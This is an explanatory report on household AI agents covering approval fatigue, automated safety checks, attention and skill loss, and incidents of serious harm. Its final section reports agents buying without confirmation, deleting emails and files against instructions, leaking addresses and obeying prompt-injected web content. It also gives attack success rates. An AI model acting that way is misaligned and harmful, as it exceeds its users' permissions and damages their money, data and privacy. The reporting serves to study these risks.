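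The largest body of evidence on approval habits comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. This looks more like sensible spot-checking than complacency, since they still intervene. But the figures don't show how many mistakes they miss, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

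Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Nearly all of those requests may be harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

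If the catch rate falls from 80 to 17 percent, the value of checking the 600-dollar flight falls from 9.60 dollars to 2.04. At a catch rate of 5 percent, the check is worth 0.60 dollars, which is less than the value of the three minutes it takes. A reflexive click takes a second or two, but it gives the user very little protection and makes the purchase look supervised.

The testers worked on practice projects where a bad command couldn't hurt them, and people probably look harder at a request to spend their own money. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, however long the session lasted. Still, even if the true catch rate were three times the measured one, people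 would miss most dangerous commands.

Familiarity with the task seems to help people recover from an agent's errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, among coding sessions that ran into trouble, experts ended 15 percent of theirs with a verified success and novices 4 percent. A language model rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent, so some of this gap comes from how expertise was defined. People will probably still catch more errors in their own grocery order than in an insurance claim, at least until they lose the knowledge they need for checking.

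### What OpenClaw users write about supervision

These studies leave out how supervision feels to people who live with an agent. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, gathered 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January and April 2026. After screening for first-person accounts, they had a language model, GPT-5 mini, record what mattered to each writer, such as privacy, cost or independence, and whether the writer got it. This produced 73,093 usable posts, and 44,767 of them described a consequence of using the agent:

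| Consequence the post describes | Posts | What mattered to the writer was met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and computing used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk or harm | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Most of the writers in the bottom row were worried about the access they had given the agent and hadn't suffered any damage, so the row doesn't mean that nine in ten users came to harm. A post belongs there only if the writer reported harm or clearly expected it, so it almost has to describe something going wrong. Similarly, people mainly mention the effort of supervising when it annoys them. Some of the contrast between the rows therefore comes from how the categories are defined.

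The people who posted were also self-selected. Someone whose agent has paid the bills for a month without trouble has little reason to post about it, while one frustrated owner can post 20 times. They were also early adopters of a program that is hard to install. Six people checked the model's coding on 400 posts, but they could see its answers first, and the same posts had helped to define the categories. The model was at least 90 percent accurate on each kind of label but did much worse on some rare categories, and risk and supervision are both rare. The percentages therefore can't serve as success rates in the net-gain formula.

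Ma and colleagues separate three things that companies often lump together as human oversight. A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as one owner's rule that the agent sends nothing without a human involved. A record lets the user review what the agent did. A request interrupts a task in progress and needs an answer. People minded gates and records little but objected to requests, especially when the agent asked again about something they had already approved, or asked where they couldn't see it. One person's OpenClaw agent ran on a computer without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared.

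### Why an approval prompt isn't oversight

Two publications from the summer of 2026 argue that approval requests shift responsibility to users without giving them real control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a careful approver has to know the task, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next step could cause, all while trying to do something else. The agent produces material to review faster than anyone can read it, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a confident explanation, and stop reading what they approve.

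Mitchell and colleagues expect people to get worse at checking agents' work as they use them more. People who rarely do a task themselves become less able to judge it, and a company that trains its agent on users' approvals may reward summaries that tired people approve without checking. The training effect is a prediction, not something they observed. Critics could argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. Much of their evidence on agents comes from programmers, including programmers' own accounts of boredom, so it is less certain how badly someone who hands an agent five errands a week would be affected.

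*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for oversight. Users need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control its limits, and be able to step in before a mistake becomes serious. Passi and Singh argue that companies mostly provide buttons for stepping in and neglect the knowledge users need to decide when to press them.

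More information doesn't solve this by itself. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take around half an hour to read. In Passi and Singh's fieldwork at a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the result was close enough to the right answer to pass. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

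People who approve each step can also miss the overall result. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* observes that a record could show 47 approvals but not their combined outcome. Someone booking a flight might approve opening the airline's site, choosing the cheaper fare and entering the passenger's name without noticing that the cheaper flight leaves from a different airport.

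The argument is strongest against frequent requests to approve small steps. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause a 50-dollar loss, and careful reading would catch half of those. Reading a request would then save 2.5 cents on average, but take 15 seconds of the user's time, worth about 8 cents. By the checking rule, a user who approves these requests without reading them is acting sensibly, and the fault lies with a design that requires approval so often. The argument is weaker against a single request to pay 600 dollars that shows the date, the airports and the total, because it is rare, it concerns the outcome, and the traveller knows enough to judge it.

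Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 percent of its requests to perform individual actions, according to Anthropic. They may take larger decisions more seriously, and plans may also contain more to disagree with. *Plan-Then-Execute* shows that a plausible plan can mislead people, so users still need to check the result after approving a plan.

### What the alternatives cost in attention

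*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that works through long, complex tasks. It recommends asking for human decisions according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and requiring less approval as an agent proves reliable. People can do this at home in several ways, which take very different amounts of attention. In the table, an agent takes 100 small actions a month across 20 tasks, five of which are purchases above the user's spending limit. An hour of the user's time is valued at 20 dollars, and the minutes are assumed for illustration, not measured.

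| Arrangement | User's time | Minutes a month | Cost in dollars | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 15 seconds each | 25 | 8.33 | People stop reading |
| Approval above a spending limit | 3 minutes per purchase | 15 | 5.00 | Misses harm that costs no money |
| Weekly summary | 3 minutes a week | 13 | 4.33 | Comes after the fact |
| Proof of completion | 30 seconds per task | 10 | 3.33 | Shows that a task is done, not that it was done well |
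| Undo period | 10 seconds per notice | 3 | 1.11 | Useless if nobody notices the mistake in time |

A spending limit applies the checking rule automatically. With the 2 percent error rate and 1-dollar check used earlier, the limit should be around 60 dollars, or lower for an agent that makes more mistakes. It also needs a monthly cap, because an agent could otherwise make twenty 50-dollar purchases without asking. Ma and colleagues recommend a ceiling that the agent can't exceed rather than an alert that the user has to watch. One OpenClaw owner set an alert for when a message used 40,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, but still found messages using more than 100,000. A dollar limit also doesn't stop an agent from deleting a photo album or sending an angry email, so those actions need their own controls.

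Summaries suit actions that the user can still reverse a few days later, such as calendar entries and email labels. Mitchell and colleagues propose having the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, which makes it easier to see how they fit together. People tend to skim long lists, so a summary works best if it highlights whatever is unusual. One of the biologists had a quick test of this kind for the fruit flies. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if two lines on a graph didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier. Similarly, a user could compare a grocery order's total with last week's. If that takes ten seconds and catches only 30 percent of errors, it is worth 18 cents on the 30-dollar order and costs about 6 cents, so it is worth doing even though the full check wasn't.

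Users need proof from outside the agent that a task is complete, since agents sometimes report success falsely. Ma and colleagues suggest that users write the test before the task begins, such as "the gym's cancellation email is in my inbox". This works well when the result matters and the method doesn't, but it works badly for finding the best flight, because a user can't tell from a genuine ticket whether the agent overlooked a cheaper one.

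An undo period takes the least attention because the user does nothing unless something is wrong. An agent could hold every email for ten minutes, or book only hotels with free cancellation. The delay is harmless for most errands, but a concert can sell out in that time, and refundable bookings often cost more. If a refundable room costs 15 dollars extra and the agent books the wrong night 2 percent of the time, paying the extra is worthwhile only when a wrong booking would cost more than 750 dollars, even if the user catches every mistake. A three-minute check before booking is usually the better choice.

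An automated check needs no attention until it blocks something. Anthropic announced in October that most Claude apps would begin using one by default on its consumer plans. It lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, in which case the agent tries another approach. In the study with 1,053 testers, this check stopped 800 dangerous commands that a human approved, while humans stopped only six that it allowed. It screens for harmful actions, not poor choices, so it could stop an agent from deleting the family's files but still let the agent buy the wrong boots.

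It also raises again Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. One possible answer, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. In a couple, one partner could add an odd item to the shared basket before the other approves it. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it, so the couple would be wise to agree on the test beforehand and reveal each planted item before the order goes out.

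## Counting what users lose in attention and skill

Checking an agent's work catches mistakes in individual tasks, but two other losses build up over months. A household that hands over its bills may lose track of what things cost, and someone who stops planning or budgeting may get worse at it. The boot example leaves out both losses, which is reasonable for one return but perhaps not for years of delegation. Most of the evidence comes from automatic payments, satellite navigation, medical software and chatbots. None of these runs errands, so the effects of agents may differ in size even where the causes are the same.

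### Bills that nobody opens

Economists call a cost salient when the person who pays it notices it. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, studied what customers do when a cost becomes less salient, using billing records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned electricity company in South Carolina. They include more than 14 million monthly household records, about 13 percent of them from customers enrolled in automatic payment.

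Customers with big houses might be keener on automatic payment, so comparing customers who enrolled with those who didn't would be misleading. Sexton instead measured how much electricity use changed after customers enrolled, and subtracted the change among customers who hadn't enrolled. Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* reports that homes used 4 to 6 percent more under automatic payment, while the paper's abstract gives 4.0 percent. Businesses used about 8 percent more, and low-income households on budget billing, which spreads seasonal costs over the year, used about 7 percent more.

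Sexton's explanation is that people who no longer have to open a bill stop paying attention to the price, act as if it were lower, and use more. But his method can't rule out that something else changed when they enrolled in automatic payments. For example, a couple with a new baby might enroll to save time and also run the heating more.

Other evidence supports the explanation but suggests a smaller effect. *Dynamic Salience with Intermittent Billing* (Gilbert and Graff Zivin, 2013) used hourly meter readings from several thousand households near San Diego and found that they used 0.6 to 1 percent less electricity in the first week after a new bill than in the rest of the month. Undoing that dip would not raise use by 4 percent, so losing sight of bills would need to have some further effect. That is possible if regular bills also teach people lasting habits, such as turning down the air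 conditioning.

### What a 5 percent rise costs

Suppose an agent pays a household's 150-dollar monthly electricity bill, and the household then uses 5 percent more electricity. The extra electricity costs 7.50 dollars a month, or 90 dollars a year. The agent saves the household perhaps five minutes a month, worth 1.67 dollars at 20 dollars an hour, so the household is 5.83 dollars a month worse off. Paying by hand would have to take 22.5 minutes for the household to break even. The 150-dollar bill is close to the American average, which was roughly 156 dollars in late 2025 according to a paper from ACEEE, an energy-efficiency organisation.

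However, the household also gets something for its 7.50 dollars, such as a cooler bedroom. Suppose it would use 2 percent more electricity if the price fell by 10 percent. At that rate, it would choose to use the extra 5 percent only if electricity were 25 percent cheaper. So it values the extra electricity at between 75 and 100 percent of the real price, or 87.5 percent on average. It pays 7.50 dollars for something it values at 6.56 dollars, and the 0.94 dollars it loses is less than the five minutes are worth.

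Automatic payment is therefore slightly worthwhile if the extra electricity makes the home more comfortable, and a clear loss if it lights empty rooms. Sexton's billing records don't show how the extra electricity was used, but a household can find out by asking what it is doing differently.

### Tolls and credit cards

Companies may also respond when customers stop noticing prices. *E-ZTAX* (Finkelstein, 2009) examined the history of 123 American toll roads, bridges and tunnels, many of which had introduced electronic payment. Finkelstein first checked that drivers notice electronic tolls less. Among 214 people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike, 85 percent of those who paid electronically guessed the toll wrong, compared with 31 percent of those who paid cash. A survey of regular commuters into New York found a similar gap.

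Finkelstein compared each toll facility with itself over time and estimated that once drivers paid about 60 percent of tolls electronically, tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than they would have been with cash alone. Drivers also responded less to toll increases, even though electronic payers who guessed the toll wrong tended to guess too high. The authorities worried less about raising tolls in election years.

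If companies behave like toll authorities, a 20-dollar gym membership could eventually cost 24 to 28 dollars once most members let software pay, even for members who still read their bills. But drivers often have no nearby alternative to a toll bridge, whereas an agent could compare gyms and move its user to a cheaper one. If many agents did that, gyms would find it harder to raise prices.

Automatic credit card payments have both a benefit and a drawback. *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) followed British cards through 2013 and 2014. Some cardholders set up an automatic payment of the minimum due, typically a small fraction of the debt, but could still pay more by hand. Missed payments fell from about 12 percent of months to 1 percent, but payments of exactly the minimum rose from 19 to 52 percent.

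People who choose the minimum may be short of money and about to pay less anyway. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore matched 3,311 cards whose holders had switched to the minimum with similar cards whose holders hadn't. Repayments on both sets followed the same course until the switch, after which the switchers repaid about 40 percent less, or 148 pounds a month. (The 40 percent comes from a coefficient of −0.4 in a logarithmic model, which is strictly a fall of 33 percent.) A second method, based on how many neighbours had switched, also found a large fall.

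A British late fee is typically 12 pounds, so missing the payment in 1 percent of months instead of 12 percent saves about 1.32 pounds a month on average. At 20 percent annual interest, leaving another 148 pounds unpaid costs 2.47 pounds in the first month. If the same shortfall recurs every month, the extra interest reaches about 14.80 pounds a month after six months. Sakaguchi and colleagues also conclude that the extra interest is much larger than the fees people avoid.

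But automatic payment's protection against late fees is valuable, because people apparently don't learn to pay on time. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Autopay Ends Credit Card Late Fees* describes a study that followed nearly 250,000 British cardholders for two years and found that paying late fees didn't teach them to avoid more. Automatic payment may also prevent some debts from going unpaid. Wang (2024), in *To Pay or Autopay?*, studied about 63,000 accounts at an American card company that twice changed how many new customers it prompted to set up automatic payment. One change implied that enrolling sharply reduced the share of debts the lender wrote off as unpaid, but the other showed no clear effect. Enrolling also made customers 20 to 29 percentage points more likely to pay exactly the minimum.

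### An agent that reads the bill

With ordinary automatic payment, users no longer have to look at the bill, and nothing checks it for them. An agent can read the bill, compare it with last year's and check it against the contract. It doesn't have to do this perfectly to do better than the user. Sexton told Duke Today that for many consumers, following electricity prices may not be worth the time, even with a display in the home.

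Software that watches a bank account and alerts its owner can save the owner money. *Sending out an SMS* describes experiments in which British banks automatically enrolled customers in text alerts about overdrafts. Alerts that gave customers time to act reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17 to 19 percent. Customers still had to move the money themselves, which an agent could do for them.

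What an agent shows its user before it pays a bill mostly determines whether the user gains or loses attention. An alert about unusual bills would catch a doubled charge but miss the slow increase that Sexton found, because a cold week can easily add the same 7.50 dollars to a 150-dollar bill. The user needs to see every total, ideally with a comparison, such as "158 dollars, 8 more than last June in similar weather". Reading that takes about 20 seconds of the user's time, worth 11 cents.

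Sexton suggests that companies require one click a month before an automatic payment goes through. Taken literally, this would bring back late fees for anyone who forgets to click. An agent could prevent this by asking a week ahead and, if it gets no answer, paying on the last day that avoids a late fee. Users also approve frequent requests without reading them, so the agent should send one message a month, not one per charge, and put the amount first.

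The size of an automatic payment matters as much as the message. Warwick Business School's *Core Insights* recommends automating the full card balance or, failing that, a fixed sum well above the minimum. This helps people who have the money but forget to pay. It does much less for people who don't have the money, because an agent can't repay a debt from an empty account. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Credit Cardholders Can’t Seem to Knock Down Balances* reports on an experiment that steered people towards fixed automatic payments and had no real effect on their card debt. Among cardholders who also had an account at the same bank, half had effectively no spare cash over 90 days.

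Finkelstein's result suggests another rule for subscriptions, which is to let the agent pay up to a set amount, such as 20 dollars for the gym, and make it ask before paying more. The user then learns of a price rise on the day it happens, which few people manage by reading card statements.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Someone who has kept a household budget for 20 years and then hands it to an agent may get worse at budgeting. A 19-year-old who has had an agent since leaving home may never learn how to budget. Both count as deskilling, but the 19-year-old probably loses more, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

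The two losses also require different studies. To find out whether existing skills decline, researchers test skilled people before and after they start relying on a machine. To find out whether a machine stops people learning, they compare beginners who practise with and without it. Records of how people use AI can't replace either study. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that such records mostly show professionals using skills they already have, which reveals little about how new ones form.

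### Drivers who follow directions

Satellite navigation is the closest everyday precedent, because millions of people have handed over a planning task they used to do several times a week. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS in their lives, then tested their spatial memory in virtual mazes without GPS. Drivers with more GPS experience did worse. Thirteen of the 50 returned three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime.

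Dahmani and Bohbot checked whether people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more, and found that heavy users hadn't started out thinking they were bad navigators. But the study tracked only 13 people and didn't assign them to use GPS or not, so something else could explain the decline.

Experiments provide better evidence that people learn less about a route when a device guides them. In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk through an unfamiliar area using a GPS device, a paper map or their memory of an earlier guided walk along the route. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the others, and drew less accurate maps than the people who had already walked the route. In 2017, Amir-Homayoun Javadi and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people navigating a simulation of London's Soho. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, tracked the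 layout of the streets when people chose their own way but not when they followed instructions.

Both experiments show that people who don't make the choices don't learn the layout, though neither shows that anyone lost an ability. People who hand tasks to agents probably miss out on learning in the same way. A driver with GPS at least sees the streets, but someone whose agent books a trip may never look at the timetable.

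### Doctors who got used to a second pair of eyes

The best-known study of skilled people losing ability through using AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using such software for some patients. They analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI, some before the software arrived and some after.

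The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes could have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies at the centres nearly doubled, for example, and tired doctors may miss more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the result as a signal that needs further testing, not an established effect.

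A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
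|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but the gain was no longer significant once the software was off, so most of it probably came from the software and not from learning. The trial is also too small to rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one.

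The two studies could both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after people stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to the software pointing out adenomas but hadn't forgotten how to recognise them. Similarly, someone at home might overlook a due date because their agent usually catches it, then become careful again within weeks of cancelling the subscription.

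### Learning with AI

Evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without AI. In a trial for Anthropic, published in 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

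How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent on the quiz on average, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these styles, so the programmers who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The groups were also small. The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later.

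*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people keep trying when help disappears, in three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In each, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on a series of problems. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

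| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment exaggerates the effect because they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing participants beforehand. The gap in solved problems then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence is fairly solid that people do worse afterwards, but mixed on whether they give up more easily.

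In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as those who never had AI. Again, people chose how to use the AI, although all the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for giving up. One is that people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, so working alone feels slower than before. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. Irritation might also explain some of the quitting. Someone who has just lost a useful tool, and earns the same either way, has little reason to work through three more fraction problems. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day.

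Longer studies give some reason for concern. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Turkish secondary school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later scored 17 percent lower without it than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed.

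*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Some seemed to use AI in place of practice, while others seemed to use it to get more out of practice, and supervised contests that ban AI appeared to select the second group. The programmers weren't assigned to either habit, but like the experiments, the study suggests that the same tool can help or harm learning, depending on whether the user still does the thinking.

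### How much of this applies at home

None of these studies tested an agent that runs a household's errands, and none measured budgeting, meal planning or friendship. How far their findings apply to these areas depends on what the user stops doing.

Budgeting is probably closest to the learning experiments. A beginner who asks an agent for a finished budget resembles the programmers who had AI write their code, and may not be able to explain later why the money ran out. But the arithmetic matters least, so if the agent adds up the spending and the user still decides what to cut, the user keeps practising the part that requires judgement.

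Planning a trip or a week is more like navigation, because people learn how the parts of a plan fit together by arranging them. Someone who always lets an agent plan the school run may not know which journey to drop when the car breaks down. But such plans draw on many kinds of knowledge, so we can't infer much about the size of the loss from a decline in maze scores.

A user whose agent suggests recipes and fills the grocery basket still cooks, and so still practises most of the skill. If the agent orders dinner instead, the user gets no practice, but neither did people who ordered by phone. People find out and remember what is happening in a friend's life partly by composing replies to messages. Handing those replies to an agent would probably weaken this knowledge rather than the ability to write, and none of the experiments on fractions or code can show by how much.

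Many household tasks also come up too rarely for people to build lasting skill at them, so users have no such skill to lose by handing these tasks to an agent. Someone who files an insurance claim every five years has forgotten the process by the next claim, and the insurer has probably redesigned the form.

### The case for letting skills go

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for actions that reduce the mental work a task requires, such as writing a list or using a calculator. People have always done this, and it can free the mind for other things. In experiments from 2015, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study a list of words in one computer file and then a list in another. People who could save the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second list. Because they no longer had to remember the first list, it interfered less with the second.

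The benefit disappeared when people had reason to think the computer might not save the file, which suggests that an agent frees attention only if its user trusts it. A parent who hands over 12 school deadlines but still worries about each one has gained little, and may now worry about the agent too. If the parent can forget the deadlines, the relief may be worth more than the few minutes it takes to enter them in a calendar.

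Offloading also doesn't have to prevent learning when people intend to learn. Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) had people copy patterns on a screen, where looking back at the original saves effort but leaves less in memory. People who had to look back as much as possible still remembered the patterns almost as well as others if they knew a memory test was coming.

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people miss knowing 20 phone numbers by heart, and hardly anyone will miss being good at filling out return forms. Practice takes time that people could spend on something else, including skills they care about more. People may even learn from an agent's work. Someone who has never kept a budget has no budgeting skill to lose, and may learn where their money goes by reading a budget that an agent prepared.

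### Which skills to keep

A skill is worth keeping if the user would need it when the agent fails, needs it to judge the agent's work, or values it for itself. Applied to common household skills, with judgements for a typical user, the test gives these results:

| Skill | When the agent fails | To judge its work | For itself | What to keep doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in return forms | Rarely needed | No | No | Nothing |
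| Budgeting | Needed within weeks | Yes | Seldom | Reading the totals and deciding what to cut |
| Comparing insurance | Can usually wait | Yes | No | Knowing what the policy must cover |
| Planning the week | Needed the same day | Yes | Sometimes | Planning a week by hand now and then |
| Cooking | Needed the same day | For recipes | Often | Cooking several dinners a week |
| Managing medication | Needed at once | Yes | No | Knowing every drug and dose |
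| Writing to friends | Needed | Yes | Yes | The writing |

It often isn't worth practising a skill that is needed only as a backup. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance each year of having to budget without the agent, and being out of practice would then add five hours to the task. If an hour of their time is worth 20 dollars, the expected loss is 10 dollars a year. Practising for an hour every three months would use 80 dollars' worth of time a year, so they would lose less by not practising.

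The result can change if the same skill helps the user catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent makes an error in 2 percent of monthly budgets, each error would cost 600 dollars, and a user who has lost the skill catches 20 percent of errors instead of 80. Checking the budget then saves an average of 2.40 dollars a month instead of 9.60, a loss of 86.40 dollars a year. Adding the 10 dollars brings the loss to 96.40 dollars, which is more than the practice costs. If an error would cost only 60 dollars, the combined loss is 18.64 dollars and the practice isn't worth it.

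Practice can also take much less than an hour a quarter. Sánchez describes a careful way for doctors to use AI, where they form their own opinion first and then treat the software's answer as one more piece of evidence. Nobody has shown that this preserves their skill, but it is easy to copy at home. Before opening the agent's monthly report, a user can guess what the household spent on food. The guess takes ten seconds, and if it is off by 200 dollars, either the user has lost track of the spending or the agent has made a mistake.

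## Putting a price on rare, serious losses

Attention and skill fade over months, but an agent with access to the wrong account can do serious harm in a minute. The boot example allowed for this with a 500-dollar loss once in 1,000 tasks, which took 50 cents off the net gain. Both the size of the loss and its rate were guesses. Users can better estimate the size by checking what their agent has access to, but the rate is much harder to find out.

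### What has gone wrong so far

Agents sometimes buy things without permission. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's early agent Operator to find cheap eggs. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying, but it ordered a dozen for 31 dollars, including fees and tip, without asking. The same mistake with a plane ticket could cost hundreds of dollars. An agent can also buy something twice, for example if a confirmation page doesn't load and it tries again.

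The best-known deletion happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

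Yue thinks the size of the real inbox was to blame. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's program compresses the earlier text, a process that Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls context compaction. Yue's instruction to wait was apparently lost in the process. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*, but most people who connect an agent to their email have never heard of compaction.

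Agents can also delete people's files. The Register reported in December 2025 that Google's coding agent Antigravity had wiped a Greek photographer's entire drive while trying to clear temporary files.

Other agents have given away private information or written to people unasked. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited them over without permission. Sellers normally share an address when selling a sofa, so a user might not think to forbid it. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that an OpenClaw agent with access to Chris Boyd's text messages had sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts.

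An agent may also follow instructions from someone other than its user. The user's request and the pages the agent reads all reach the model as text, and the model can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this attack on Perplexity's browser, Comet. When asked to summarise a page, Comet followed hidden instructions and gave away a login code from the user's email. Nobody lost anything in the demonstration.

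In tests Anthropic published in August 2025, such attacks succeeded against its browser agent 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model in a different test, and wrote that this was still a meaningful risk. Several generations of models have come out since then.

These rates are per attack, not per task. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an attack, 1 percent of attacks succeed, and an agent reads 50 pages per task. Then about one task in 2,000 goes wrong, and if each successful attack loses the user $500, the average cost is 25 cents per task. The figure of one page in 1,000 is a guess, and the real share will probably rise as more people give agents access to their money.

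Evidence from banks is harder to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that American banks have found agents inside customers' accounts, and that some of these agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. But they also say that many banks can't reliably tell whether a user directed what an agent did. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He thinks people aren't using agents that way in their financial lives, so the small number doesn't show that agents are safe with money.

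Better models won't necessarily cause fewer serious losses. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns about its behaviour in testing. TechSpot reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model was more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying when a website blocks it will complete more returns, but it may also get around a limit its user wanted it to respect.

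### How an average can mislead

Without any serious losses, the boot return would gain its user 3 dollars. The table shows what happens when a 500-dollar loss is more or less common:

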